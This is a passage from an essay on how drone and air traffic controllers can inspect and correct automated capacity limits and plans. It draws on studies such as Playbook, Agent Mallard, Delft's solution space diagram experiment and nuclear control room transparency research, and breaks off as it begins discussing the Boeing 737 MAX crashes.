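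They prefer Care-Integra, an approach from Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic management across Europe. It models air traffic management as a set of human and machine agents that process information. The system reaches capacity when any one of them is overloaded. This approach identifies the bottleneck instead of assuming it, but someone still has to judge what counts as overload for human agents.

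An operator who traces such a sector capacity back to its inputs therefore reaches somebody's judgement about workload, whereas the drone controller would reach a distance in metres. The record should identify who made the judgement and for what kind of traffic. A capacity that controllers judged reasonable for steady traffic along airways may be too high when thunderstorms send all the aircraft through the same gap.

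### Which constraint holds the limit down

Suppose the automation in the constructed district also calculates limits for radio and noise. The conflict limit is 30 drones, the radio limit is 34 and the noise limit is 40. Under Bulusu and Polishchuk's rule, the suggested limit is the lowest of the three, 30, so conflicts are the binding constraint.

New positioning equipment might reduce the separation distance from 50 m to 25 m, which would raise the conflict limit to 42. The suggested limit would rise only to 34, because radio would become the binding constraint. A city that bought the equipment would gain room for four more drones, rather than the 12 it might expect from the conflict limit alone. The display should therefore show the next-lowest limits as well as the binding one.

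Radio capacity is a plausible input to the limit. *Trade-off Between Airspace and Channel Capacity for Low-altitude Wireless Network* (2026) counts the drones that can be admitted while each still gets adequate communication. By this measure, two districts with the same number of drones per square kilometre can have different capacities. According to the paper, airspace studies usually calculate how much traffic fits within geometric, operational or risk constraints, while wireless capacity studies take the number of users as given.

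The constraint may also lie in how the automation grants flights. Some systems reserve a block of airspace for each flight for a certain time and refuse any other flight whose block would overlap it. *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes* (2026) cites earlier results in which finer reservations nearly doubled the share of missions accepted. If large blocks already filled the constructed district at 25 drones, moving the slider from 30 to 40 would not let any more drones take off, and the heat map would not show why.

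The lowest-limit rule contains no weights, since every limit has to hold and less noise can't make up for more danger. But the planners still make trade-offs when they choose the measures. In the Bay Area simulations, the average flight was never lengthened by more than 10%, even with 200,000 flights a day. The worst-affected flight passed 10% at much lower traffic, from somewhat over 80,000 flights a day with the 20 m collision distance. With 100,000 flights a day, more than 20 flights over three days travelled over twice their direct distance. Whether the airspace is efficient at that level depends on whether the planner cares about the average customer or the worst-affected one. The label "efficiency: within limit" doesn't show this choice, so the operator also needs to see which measure the planner chose. If the automation uses weights, it should show those too.

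Throughput is another possible measure. Bulusu, Sengupta and colleagues (2018), in *A Throughput-Based Capacity Metric for Low-Altitude Airspace*, simulated traffic flow with three methods of avoiding conflicts and two minimum separations, and found a threshold specific to each method. Replacing the drones' avoidance software could therefore change a city's capacity even if the streets, demand and tolerated risk stayed the same.

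### How much the limit moves

Seeing an input doesn't help an operator much unless they know whether it matters. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes when one input changes. The following analysis is for the constructed district and considers only conflicts.

| Change, with everything else as before | New limit |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 30 |
| Separation distance of 100 m | 21 |
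| Separation distance of 25 m | 42 |
| Speed of 20 m/s | 26 |
| Tolerated rate of 15 conflicts an hour | 21 |
| Tolerated rate of 60 conflicts an hour | 42 |
| Drones divided equally between two separate heights | 42 |

The limit changes less than the inputs do, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drones. Doubling the distance cuts the limit by only 30%. For the same reason, exceeding the limit by three drones, or 10%, raises conflicts by 21%, from 29.9 to 36.3 an hour. An operator about to allow a few more drones would benefit from seeing the increase in conflicts.

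The row with two heights draws on Tra and colleagues' study of airspace divided into layers. Drones at different heights don't conflict, so splitting them between two heights removes about half the pairs that could conflict. The calculation leaves out drones that climb or descend through the other layer, and their crossings would bring back some conflicts. The study also assigned headings to layers, which reduces conflicts further because aircraft in the same layer then approach each other more slowly.

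Real systems may be more sensitive to their inputs than this table shows. Bulusu and colleagues describe an early test of the threshold method in the Bay Area and Norrköping, Sweden. They measured the largest group of drones in conflict with one another at the same time, and accepted groups of up to three. Small changes in the amount of traffic or the required separation could change the airspace from almost certainly acceptable to almost certainly unacceptable. Near such a threshold, an input that had little effect in yesterday's sensitivity analysis may have a large one today, so the automation has to redo the analysis as conditions change.

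The limit may be sensitive to the separation distance, but this does no harm unless the distance is also uncertain. If the engineers know only that the drones need between 50 and 100 m, the system should suggest a range of 21 to 30 drones, because a single figure would give the operator false confidence.

Some uncertainty would remain even with better data, because the formula predicts an average and some hours are worse than others. If conflicts occur independently of one another, a district with 30 drones will exceed 30 conflicts in a little under half of all hours, even when every input is correct. A city that wanted to exceed 30 conflicts in no more than one hour in twenty would have to set the limit at 26 drones. "At most 30 conflicts an hour" could mean an average of 30 or a maximum that is rarely exceeded, and the display should make clear which one the automation has used.

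### Wrong data, wrong model, wrong priorities

A suggested limit can be wrong in at least three ways, and a view of the derivation doesn't reveal them equally well.

Tracing the limit to its inputs is most promising when the data are wrong. Examples are the outdated separation distance and a count that misses drones that aren't reporting their positions. Showing the source and age of each input helps the operator spot stale data. It helps less with data that are current but wrong, because a faulty receiver can send a bad position every second with a current time stamp. To catch that error, the operator needs independent evidence, such as radar or a warning about the receiver. Lundberg and Johansson mention that new automation may show the status of equipment, such as sensors, alongside the basis of its computation, though in this case equipment status is part of that basis.

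A wrong model is harder to notice than a wrong input. If the display states that the drones are evenly spread, an operator who sees half of them crowded around one hub can conclude that the limit is too high. But if the model leaves out wind, the display shows nothing about wind for the operator to question. An experienced controller might notice the omission, and a list of what the model deliberately ignores, like the one Bulusu and colleagues give for their simulations, would help.

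The automation could also compare its predictions with what happens. If it predicts 30 conflicts an hour and counts 70, the difference is far too large to be chance, and something in the model probably doesn't fit the district. This comparison works well for crowding around a hub, but it may fail completely for the outdated separation distance, because that error affects both the prediction and the count. The automation would count only pairs that come within 50 m, and it would find about 30 of them, as predicted. It would miss the other 30 or so pairs, which pass between 50 and 100 m apart, and an operator could take the close match as proof that the limit is sound.

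Priorities are different again, because no observation of the traffic can show that 30 conflicts an hour is the wrong number to tolerate. The view can show what the priority is and what it implies. For example, MITRE has proposed a limit of one lost drone per 1,000 flight hours. Thirty drones together fly 30 hours in every hour, so the limit allows them 0.03 losses an hour. If they have 30 conflicts an hour, no more than one conflict in 1,000 may end with the loss of a drone. Tolerating 30 conflicts an hour is therefore reasonable only if the drones' collision avoidance is that good, and an operator or an inspector can ask whether it is.

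Working through the calculation also reveals a choice between two rules that can't be seen from the limit of 30 drones alone. The city could tolerate 30 conflicts an hour across the whole district, or one conflict per flight hour. With good positioning data, both rules allow 30 drones. If the required separation rises to 100 m, the district-wide rule allows 21 drones and the rule per flight hour allows only 15, because fewer drones fly fewer hours and are therefore allowed fewer conflicts. Kendall and Clarke make a similar distinction, relating the number of conflicts per unit of time to the controller's workload and the probability of a conflict per aircraft to the risk that each aircraft runs. If a city wants to protect individual flights but has written its rule for the whole district, its system has the wrong priority, and nobody would notice while the positioning data is good because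 both rules give the same limit.

An operator who disagrees with a priority usually has no authority to change it, so the display should show who set the threshold, when and why. Some of this material should exist in the European Union. *Assessing Safety for U-space Airspace* (Schweiger, Moreno Solana and colleagues, 2024) notes that the regulation on U-space, the EU's framework for managing drone traffic, requires member states to assess the risks of such airspace. A link from "30 an hour" to the assessment behind it would let a controller see whether the people who chose the number had in mind a district with a hospital and a helicopter pad.

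## Tracing a plan to the actions that carry it out

Suppose the drones' positions have become less accurate, so the limit has dropped from 30 drones to 21, and the controller of the constructed district has checked the new limit and agrees with it. Thirty drones are in the air, and companies are requesting 60 flights an hour, each lasting half an hour. A limit of 21 drones leaves room for only 42 flights an hour. The slider doesn't show what the automation will do about the other 18.

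### From the limit to single flights

The automation first needs a generic plan (level 3), which can be to delay flights, reroute them around the district or refuse them. At this stage, the controller can check whether a type of plan could work at all. Delay alone would work badly here, because 18 flights would be waiting after one hour and 36 after two. If the limit returned to 30 after the first hour, nine of the 18 waiting flights could take off at once. The other nine would have to wait until demand fell, because a limit of 30 drones only just allows 60 flights an hour.

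Suppose the automation therefore plans to reroute some flights and postpone others. Of the 60 flights an hour, 36 deliver parcels, 12 only cross the district, eight inspect roofs and four carry medical supplies. The automation decides to send the 12 crossing flights around the district and postpone six roof inspections until the evening. These decisions about services and times belong to level 2, where the controller can check whether the companies and their drones can do what the plan requires. The detour adds eight minutes to a half-hour flight. Five of the crossing flights can't take the detour because their company's drones can stay in the air for only 35 minutes, so the plan falls five flights short. To make up the difference, the automation postpones the other two inspections and holds back three parcel flights.

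The controller can also look for side-effects at this level. The detour takes seven flights an hour over a neighbouring district, which has its own limit and residents who may dislike the noise.

Exceptions may become visible only at level 1, where the plan turns into instructions for particular drones. For example, if the plan is to "hold back three parcel flights an hour", one of the three might be carrying medicine to the hospital. The automation treats it as an ordinary parcel flight because a parcel company operates it, so the controller would not recognize the problem until seeing what is on board.

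Even if every step goes to plan, the actions may not serve the goal. The rerouted drones could bunch together just outside the district. The district would then contain 21 drones, as the limit requires, but some of the conflicts would only have moved outside it. To notice this, the controller has to follow the plan down to the drones' positions, then make an upward transition to judge how those positions affect safety.

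### What each step should record

A controller can make these checks quickly only if the system has stored how the steps are connected. A hierarchical plan stores these connections by dividing each large step into smaller ones and recording which larger step each belongs to. Part of the record for the constructed plan might look like this.

| Step | Level | Parent | Preconditions | Assigned resources |
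| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut traffic by 18 flights an hour | 3 | The limit of 21 drones, for safe traffic | Demand stays at 60 flights an hour | The flight approval system |
| Reroute seven crossing flights an hour | 2 | The cut in traffic | The next district has room, and the batteries last 38 minutes | The detour route |
| Postpone eight roof inspections an hour | 2 | The cut in traffic | The inspections can wait until evening | Evening take-off times |
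| Hold back three parcel flights an hour | 2 | The cut in traffic | The cargo is not urgent | Waiting places at the delivery hub |
| Hold parcel flight 207 for 40 minutes | 1 | The hold on parcel flights | The cargo is not urgent | Landing pad 4 |

A controller who wonders why flight 207 is still on the ground can follow the parents up to the limit. Reading down from the limit shows how the automation is enforcing it. The preconditions show which steps a change would affect. If the neighbouring district fills up, the system can find every step that depends on having room there and warn the controller before the first drone arrives.

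A step may need more than one parent. The detour might also keep drones away from a football match. If the record lists only the limit, the automation may cancel the detour as soon as the limit rises and send the drones over the stadium.

Research on delegating tasks to drones offers a formal version of such a record. *Delegation-Based Collaboration* represents a task as a plan, its goal, and a set of constraints. Keeping the goal separate from the plan lets the system or the operator check whether a plan that is running correctly still achieves its goal. *A Distributed Task Specification Language* adds that drones need to expand and modify parts of a task as they delegate them to one another. The drones may therefore later be following a different plan from the one the operator approved, so the record has to change with it.

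### Delegating with a playbook

The Playbook method lets a person delegate work at a high level and then inspect or change the lower steps. The name comes from team sports, where a captain can start a complicated move by calling its name because all the players have learned the same moves. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that a person and an automated system likewise need to share a hierarchical model of the tasks.

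In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) describe a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. Its task model contains the tasks that the aircraft can perform, the smaller tasks within each one, and the order in which some of them must happen. Missions against an airfield, for example, always include flying in, attacking and flying out. They may also include suppressing air defences, either before the attack or alongside it.

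The operator chooses a type of mission and must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then leave the lower steps to a planning program. According to Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, as few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, can open any task and decide how the aircraft should carry it out, for example by choosing which aircraft to use or whether they fly in formation. The planner continuously checks whether the plan is still feasible and can grey out options that earlier choices have ruled out. It has to follow the operator's choices or report why it cannot complete a plan that includes them. Once the planner has filled in the remaining steps, the interface displays its decisions, and the operator can retract choices and try again.

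Miller and colleagues also consider how far down this should go, distinguishing the lowest-level tasks that a person can or would want to deal with from those that the software has to reason about. A person might tell an aircraft to move to a position and leave the wing flaps to the software. A plan that specified everything in advance would include a flap setting to a hundredth of a degree at a particular hundredth of a second, and would be out of date before take-off.

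Some of the lower steps therefore don't exist yet when the operator approves the plan. If a pilot tells an unmanned aircraft to reconnoitre an area, the aircraft may choose any path and speed. The pilot can't inspect the path yet, only the limits within which the aircraft will choose it. Similarly, the drone controller doesn't know at noon which parcel flight the automation will hold back at five o'clock, but can see the rule for choosing it.

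What the operator needs to check also depends on what they delegated. Miller distinguishes five things a person can give to automation: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and priorities. An operator who delegates a goal has reason to inspect the means, because the automation may use any that are available. If the operator delegates a plan instead, the automation must follow it whatever the outcome, so the operator has more reason to watch the outcome.

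The prototype handled plans and things to include, but its task model contained goals only implicitly. An operator could see that flying in was part of an airfield mission, but the model did not separately record what the mission was supposed to achieve. Miller suggests adding plan–goal graphs, in which plans alternate with the goals they serve. He also wants the planner to monitor a mission in progress and report when headwinds or broken equipment will probably make the larger plan fail. Monitoring was work for a later version, because the prototype was for planning missions on the ground beforehand.

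Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot save people mental work if they must know everything it is doing and why. He proposes that the act of delegation should determine what the automation communicates. For example, a controller who has asked for 18 fewer flights an hour and no delays to medical flights needs to know if the cut falls short or a medical flight might be delayed, but probably doesn't need a message about every postponed roof-inspection flight.

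Some experimental evidence supports delegating in this way. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) studied people who supervised several robots in RoboFlag, a capture-the-flag game, and reported better performance with a flexible delegation interface. But better performance in a game does not show that operators can find a fault in a plan by inspecting its lower steps.

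### Planning drone traffic in a simulator

*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* applies some of these ideas to traffic over a city. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius began with a workshop for four people. Three worked in air traffic control, and the fourth, who flew drones as a hobby, managed incidents and airport equipment. The participants placed geofences in a simulated city and watched the traffic respond. From the discussion, the researchers identified 19 situations that might cause problems, including rogue drones, football matches and fires.

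The researchers then developed scenarios around "The Computer in Brussels", the centralised automation that the participants kept mentioning. In a second workshop by video, they presented one scenario to five people with a background in air traffic control. The scenario followed an imaginary controller named Sam, who places and adjusts ready-made components, such as geofences, in the airspace.

Participants discussed an ambulance helicopter at length. It would approach at low altitude, and one participant pointed out that it might land somewhere other than the hospital. The group considered a geofence that moves with the helicopter, a fixed temporary geofence, and a dedicated tube of airspace. The choice depended on whether the drones could comply. The participants concluded that automation or someone else would have to act if the controller had no time.

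The researchers identify two ways in which automation could restrict the controller here. If its designers did not include tubes, the controller can't use one, even after realising that a tube is the best solution. And if the automation clears the drones out of the way by itself, the controller may be unable to exempt some of them, such as a drone on its way to the same emergency.

The episode the researchers played through in their simulator covers one part of Sam's scenario. In the original version, two delivery services were already in conflict when the controller stepped in. The researchers instead had both services approved but not yet flying, so that the controller could solve the problem in advance.

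The operator first looked at the delivery areas and the shortest routes to them, then fast-forwarded to see the traffic once it had built up. Red crosses marked the predicted conflicts. The operator then put geofences around the two delivery hubs to keep crossing traffic out, and finally separated the remaining routes by altitude, fast-forwarding between these steps to see what had changed. Four times in the episode, the operator judged the overall situation, acted on lower levels, inspected the result and then reassessed the whole.

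The episode took 3 minutes and 23 seconds, but the researchers knew the simulator and had played the scenario several times, so a working controller might need longer.

The simulator connects a plan to its execution when the user adds or moves a geofence. The delivery services then have to renegotiate their flight plans, the simulated drones fly the new routes, and the user can see whether the change has removed the conflicts. But because the display stops at level 3, the user cannot see how much noise or delay the change causes. The red crosses prompt the user to restrict traffic but do not show the available ways of doing so.

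Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius describe the simulation as medium-fidelity and the scenarios as low-fidelity. The controllers' responses suggested that they found the situations realistic, but nobody tested the design in the field, and the researchers don't know how well the results would carry over to practice. They also didn't analyze the automation's internal mechanisms. The study therefore helps identify what a controller would need to see and change, but it can't show that controllers make better decisions when they inspect an automated plan.

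### Two designs from ordinary air traffic control

In the 2025 study by Lundberg and colleagues, a digital assistant called DEMA showed controllers the problem it had to solve but not its plan for solving it. Two controllers tried the first two versions in a simulator while the other participants watched. For each situation, the screen showed the routes of the aircraft (level 2) and where they would conflict (level 1). The controllers could not see how well the assistant's plan would work if another aircraft changed its route. A list of the plan's preconditions might have partly addressed this concern.

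Each message also had a timer, and if the controller did nothing, the assistant took a default action. A controller still inspecting the situation when the time ran out would have accepted the default without deciding to.

The version that the participants helped design gives the controller something more suitable to inspect, because it presents a specific route when the controller can approve or reject it. In its scenario, an aircraft flying from Norway to Poland has to take a detour, and it may be half an hour before a direct route becomes available. The controller asks the assistant to watch for one. When a route clears the restricted area, the assistant opens the controllers' usual conflict-checking tool with that route already displayed, and the controller needs about ten seconds to check it for other aircraft. The participants tried this version in the simulator the same day, but nobody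 measured its effect on their work.

Agent Mallard offers much more to inspect. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes this rules-based system, which is designed for aircraft that follow fixed, satellite-guided routes with parallel lanes. It resolves conflicts by choosing from a ranked list of standard manoeuvres. Before it accepts a manoeuvre, it simulates the whole sector to check whether the change causes another conflict. The simulations include different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact.

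Mallard's plans come close to the record described above. Each planned action has a trigger, an instruction and a condition that shows when the action is complete. Each action is part of a manoeuvre, which is part of one aircraft's flight plan, which is part of a plan for the whole sector. If two aircraft are heading towards each other, for instance, Mallard might move both to parallel lanes and return them to their routes once they have passed. Their position triggers the return, rather than a set time, so the plan still works if the wind delays one of them. When a simulation predicts a conflict, Mallard traces it to the planned actions responsible and replaces only that part of the plan.

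Kent and colleagues propose letting controllers see the plan for the whole sector, open the chain of actions for one aircraft, or replay how Mallard classified a conflict and which manoeuvre it chose. These detailed views are mainly for training and later analysis. In routine work, a simpler display would show the proposed trajectories, the places where instructions will be due, and the instructions ready for the controller's review. The controller could still open the detailed views.

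The controller could not find a full comparison of the alternatives in these views, because Mallard stops searching when it finds a safe plan for the sector. It ranks descending above climbing, so if a descent works, it may never simulate a climb. A controller who would have preferred the climb can learn that the descent ranked higher and passed the simulation, but not whether the climb would have been better.

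Active UK controllers and instructors walked through example scenarios and judged that Mallard's logic broadly matched their own and that its manoeuvres were sound for the conflicts they saw. In early tests on a few training scenarios, Mallard resolved conflicts without causing new ones. But the displays are only prototypes, and Kent and colleagues have not yet evaluated them with controllers. The walkthroughs suggest that controllers can follow the logic when someone presents it to them, but it is still unknown whether they would spot a bad plan on the screen during a shift.

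### Correcting the plan at the right level

In the constructed district, the controller has found the parcel flight carrying medicine and wants it to leave. The most obvious correction is to release that drone. Lundberg and Johansson consider this option for their heat map and slider. The operator could monitor which flights the automation refuses and overrule it one drone at a time, but this would make the work closer to manual control. With 18 flights an hour to review, the controller would have to check one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

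Each correction would also require an upward transition. If the controller releases one flight and holds back no other, there will be 22 drones in the air. By the formula behind the limit, conflicts would rise from about 29 an hour to 32, which is more than the city allows. After acting on level 1, the controller would have to work out the consequences on level 4 without help.

It would be better to tell the automation that all medical cargo has priority, whichever company carries it. The medicine could then leave, the automation would find another flight to hold back, and the controller would not have to look for the next case. Lundberg and Johansson describe interventions that people might want to make at each of the six levels. In the constructed district, they might look like this.

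| What the controller discovers | Matching action | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A major fire has broken out | Tell the automation that this is now an emergency | 6 |
| The plan takes no account of noise | Add quiet streets to the goals | 5 |
| Medicine on parcel drones has no priority | Give priority to all medical cargo | 4 |
| The queue of delayed flights keeps growing | Refuse some flights instead of delaying them | 3 |
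| The detour is too long for one company's drones | Take that company off the detour | 2 |
| One drone has a failing battery | Take that drone out of service | 1 |

Correcting a single drone makes sense when only that drone has the problem, as with the failing battery. If the same correction would apply to the next similar flight, the controller should usually change the rule or the plan instead. A display that lets the controller inspect single flights but offers only a button to release them encourages correcting flights one at a time, even when the rule or plan needs changing. Offering only a slider for the limit is no better, because raising the limit might let the medicine through but would also let through several ordinary parcels.

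The controller may lack the authority to take the matching action. A controller might not be allowed to change the city's priorities, for example, but could be allowed to exempt a particular hospital's deliveries for the afternoon. The interface should offer that exemption and show how it would affect the number of drones and conflicts before the controller confirms it. Playbook's feasibility checks and Mallard's simulations could both help with this, although their designers built them mainly to check plans before execution.

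An override also has to remain in effect when the system replans. In Playbook, the operator's choices are constraints that the planner must respect. Mallard reviews its plans every few seconds, so if a controller changed only the current instruction, Mallard might reverse the change at the next review. Mallard has a rule that stops it from reversing its own manoeuvres until the aircraft are clear of each other. A controller's override would need similar protection and a clear end point, such as the landing of the last medical flight. Kent and colleagues leave the procedure for overriding Mallard to future work.

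## Whether seeing the lower levels helps operators catch faulty advice

In *Supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice in a supervisory air traffic control task*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) at Delft University of Technology came close to testing whether controllers would spot a bad plan on the screen. Participants supervised automation that sometimes gave dangerous advice because one aircraft had reported the wrong position. All of them had a display of the constraints on each aircraft, and half could also make it highlight which aircraft caused which constraint. Both groups had the same data and advice, so they differed mainly in how explicitly the display showed the relation between levels.

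### The solution space diagram

The display is called the solution space diagram, and it shows which combinations of speed and heading are safe for one aircraft. Suppose the controller is responsible for aircraft A, and aircraft B is nearby at the same altitude. The software builds A's diagram in four steps:

1. It draws a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around B, because A must stay at least that far away.
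2. It treats B as standing still and A as moving at their relative velocity, which is A's velocity minus B's. Two lines from A that just touch the circle form a triangle. If the relative velocity points into the triangle, A will come too close to B.
3. Controllers give pilots actual speeds and headings, not relative ones, so the software shifts the triangle by B's velocity. The controller can then compare the triangle directly with an arrow that shows A's own velocity.
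4. It adds a triangle for every other aircraft, and two circles for A's lowest and highest speeds.

A is safe if its arrow ends between the two circles and outside every triangle. The controller resolves a conflict by dragging the tip of the arrow out of the triangle.

A triangle also gives clues about the aircraft that causes it. It opens roughly towards that aircraft, its tip shows the aircraft's velocity, and it is wider when the aircraft is closer. Bijsterbosch's master's thesis, *Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making* (2015), which covers the same experiment, gives the width as:

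angle = 2 × arcsin(5 / distance in nautical miles)

The triangle is therefore about 29 degrees wide if B is 20 nautical miles away, and about 14 degrees wide if B is 40 nautical miles away. With a few aircraft, a controller can match each triangle to its aircraft. This gets harder in busy traffic, where the triangles overlap.

The researchers added two links to help with this. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and hovering over an aircraft highlighted its triangle. Clicking is a downward transition, from a constraint to the aircraft that caused it, and hovering is an upward one.

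Borst and colleagues call these means–ends links. They are closer to the computed-from relation, one of the six described earlier, because the software calculates each triangle from an aircraft's position and velocity. The experiment is therefore more relevant to checking how the automation reached its advice than to checking how it will carry out a plan.

### A gap that looked safe

The main screen showed aircraft positions from radar, but the diagram used positions broadcast by the aircraft. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. Field studies have found errors of this size.

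The diagram then showed that aircraft's triangle in the wrong place. When two aircraft flew one behind the other, this error could leave a safe-looking gap between their triangles. The automation advised steering into the gap, which would have brought the aircraft too close to the one with the faulty report.

Participants could discover the error because the triangle no longer matched the aircraft's position on the radar screen. The links made the two easier to compare, but they would not have helped if the radar had contained the same error. The mismatch also shrinks with distance. For an aircraft crossing the line of sight at right angles, the triangle is off by about 21 degrees at 20 nautical miles and by less than 9 degrees at 50. Beyond that distance, Borst and colleagues considered the error too small to notice by eye.

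The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft. All had used the diagram before, but none was a professional controller. Eight of them had the links. Everyone worked with and without the fault, both in simple traffic on organised routes and in complex traffic with crossing points spread across the sector. The sector held about 11 aircraft at a time.

The automation gave four pieces of advice in each run, and three were wrong when there was a fault. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece, after which the automation would carry it out anyway. The researchers had written the advice in advance but told participants that a computer generated it. They also warned participants about position errors and demonstrated two during training.

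### What the links changed

Participants thought aloud during the runs. To count as diagnosing the fault, they had to identify the aircraft and explain that its reported position lagged behind the radar. The table gives the main effects of the links.

| Measure | With the links | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis of the fault in complex traffic | More successful | Yes (p = 0.046) |
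| Diagnosis of the fault in simple traffic | No reliable difference | No |
| Rejection of wrong advice | More often | No |
| Acceptance of correct advice | No reliable difference | No |
| Time to respond to advice, simple traffic with a fault | Longer | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Number of diagrams opened, simple traffic with a fault | More | Yes (p = 0.035) |
| Workload | No reliable difference | No |
| Manual commands | Fewer | No |

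The improvement in diagnosis is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers tested the two kinds of traffic separately, and a common correction for running two tests would have required a p-value below 0.025. In his thesis, Bijsterbosch reports a significant improvement in both kinds of traffic (p = 0.027 and 0.022). His results may differ from those in the 2017 article because the thesis counts a detection when the participant found the right aircraft, and because it describes two rounds of runs where the article describes one. Bijsterbosch, Borst and colleagues (2016), in *Sensor Failure Diagnosis in Air Traffic Control*, also claim better detection in general, especially in complex traffic. The 2017 article is the most cautious of the three accounts.

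According to the thesis, people in both groups noticed that something was wrong, but those with the links were better at finding the aircraft responsible. This fits earlier results from Ham and Yoon and from Burns, in which placing related items together helped people diagnose faults.

The researchers did not time the diagnosis itself. Where response times to advice differed significantly, people with the links were slower, although the researchers had expected them to be faster. People with the links also opened more diagrams, so they seem to have spent the extra time investigating. Workload was higher when there was a fault, whether or not people had the links.

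Better diagnosis did not reliably lead to better decisions. In the thesis, people without the links accepted 17 of 24 pieces of wrong advice in simple traffic and 21 of 24 in complex traffic. People with the links accepted fewer, 13 and 16 respectively, but that was still more than half.

These counts probably exaggerate how often the advice fooled people. Participants could steer an aircraft manually only after the automation had given advice about it, so many of them accepted advice just to gain control of the aircraft. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button. Borst and colleagues therefore don't consider acceptance a good measure of whether people detected the fault.

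Only six participants used the system as the researchers had intended. The others tried to take manual control of as much traffic as they could, and the links seem to have helped by showing them other ways to resolve a conflict. Borst and colleagues see a dilemma here, because a display that lets people check advice also shows them alternatives, which may make them more likely to disagree with good advice.

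Few people used the links mainly for downward transitions. Hovering was more common than clicking, although the researchers had expected clicking to be faster. Three participants worked out the method the researchers considered best, which was to click a triangle near the advice and then hover over the highlighted aircraft to sort out any overlaps. Two of them rejected most of the wrong advice. This is promising for top-down search, but one participant without the links also rejected nearly all of the wrong advice.

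Clicking may have been less popular because it sometimes required an extra step. If a participant was inspecting one diagram when advice opened another, the clicking function stayed with the old diagram until the participant selected the new one. This step is easy to skip with 30 seconds available.

Some participants noticed the position error but misunderstood it. They thought the aircraft was to one side of its reported track, when it was further ahead. They concluded that the advice was inefficient but safe, so they accepted it and adjusted the route. They had to intervene again later because they had not dealt with the real error. Finding a fault at a lower level helps only if the operator also works out how it affects the advice, which is an upward transition.

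### Transparent automation in nuclear control rooms

The Delft participants were not working controllers. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed nuclear operating crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the whole plant.

In two of the experiments, the researchers made the automation of individual components transparent, including controllers, protections and interlocks. An interlock might, for example, prevent a pump from starting while a valve is closed. Transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance in both.

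The remaining experiment studied automation that carried out operating procedures. Separate displays showed what this automated agent was doing, but the benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from components to automated agents.

There are several plausible reasons for the difference. If an interlock stops a pump that the crew is trying to start, they already want to know why, and can use information about the interlock to find out. An automated procedure acts without the crew, so knowing which step it has reached may not change what they do unless they have to intervene.

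The separate displays may also have made it harder to connect a step of the procedure with its effect on the plant. If so, the lack of benefit could come from the missing link between levels rather than from the information itself. Alternatively, the displays may have demanded too much attention. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites a 2009 simulator experiment as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

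The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the procedure study changed both the kind of automation and how it was displayed. Researchers could separate them by giving crews the same procedure automation with and without links to the affected parts of the plant.

The result matters for drone traffic because automation that enforces a congestion limit chooses and carries out a series of actions while the operator watches. This makes it more like an automated procedure than an interlock, and the more favourable nuclear results come from interlocks.

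### What the studies varied

Studies of transparency often change several things at once. The most direct tests of whether operators need to see the relations between levels keep the information the same and change only how the display connects it. Studies that add information from more levels are less direct, and studies of explanations in general are the least direct.

| What the researchers varied | Evidence | Result |
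| --- | --- | --- |
| Relations between levels | The links of Borst and colleagues, Ham and Yoon's grouped layout, and Burns's displays | Better diagnosis, but no reliable improvement in decisions about advice |
| Amount of information about the system or its automation | Ham and Yoon's added functions and balances, and the experiments of Skraaning and Jamieson | Benefits in several tests, but not for automated procedures |
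| Explanation in general | Tests of a military model of transparency | Inconsistent |

Only Borst and colleagues tested the relations with automated advice.

The military model in the last row, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, recommends that an automated agent communicate its goals, its reasoning and the outcomes it expects. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed attempts to validate it and found that task performance sometimes improved as predicted, but not always. Some results for trust were strong, but they were inconsistent. Designers had also interpreted the model differently, so two studies of "the same" transparency could involve very different displays. These studies can suggest whether people benefit from being told more, but they don't show whether tracing a result to its inputs helps.

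Improvements that come from better sensors can also be mistaken for the effect of a better display. Borst and colleagues cite an experiment by Reising and Sanderson in which an ecological display gave the best diagnosis when the system had enough sensors to support it. Designers should not expect the same result from adding links to a system with too few sensors, because an operator may follow a link correctly and still find no evidence of what went wrong.

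### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a crew has no usable way to trace a warning to its cause. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be climbing too steeply. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found that MCAS on the Lion Air flight had relied on a single faulty sensor, according to Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

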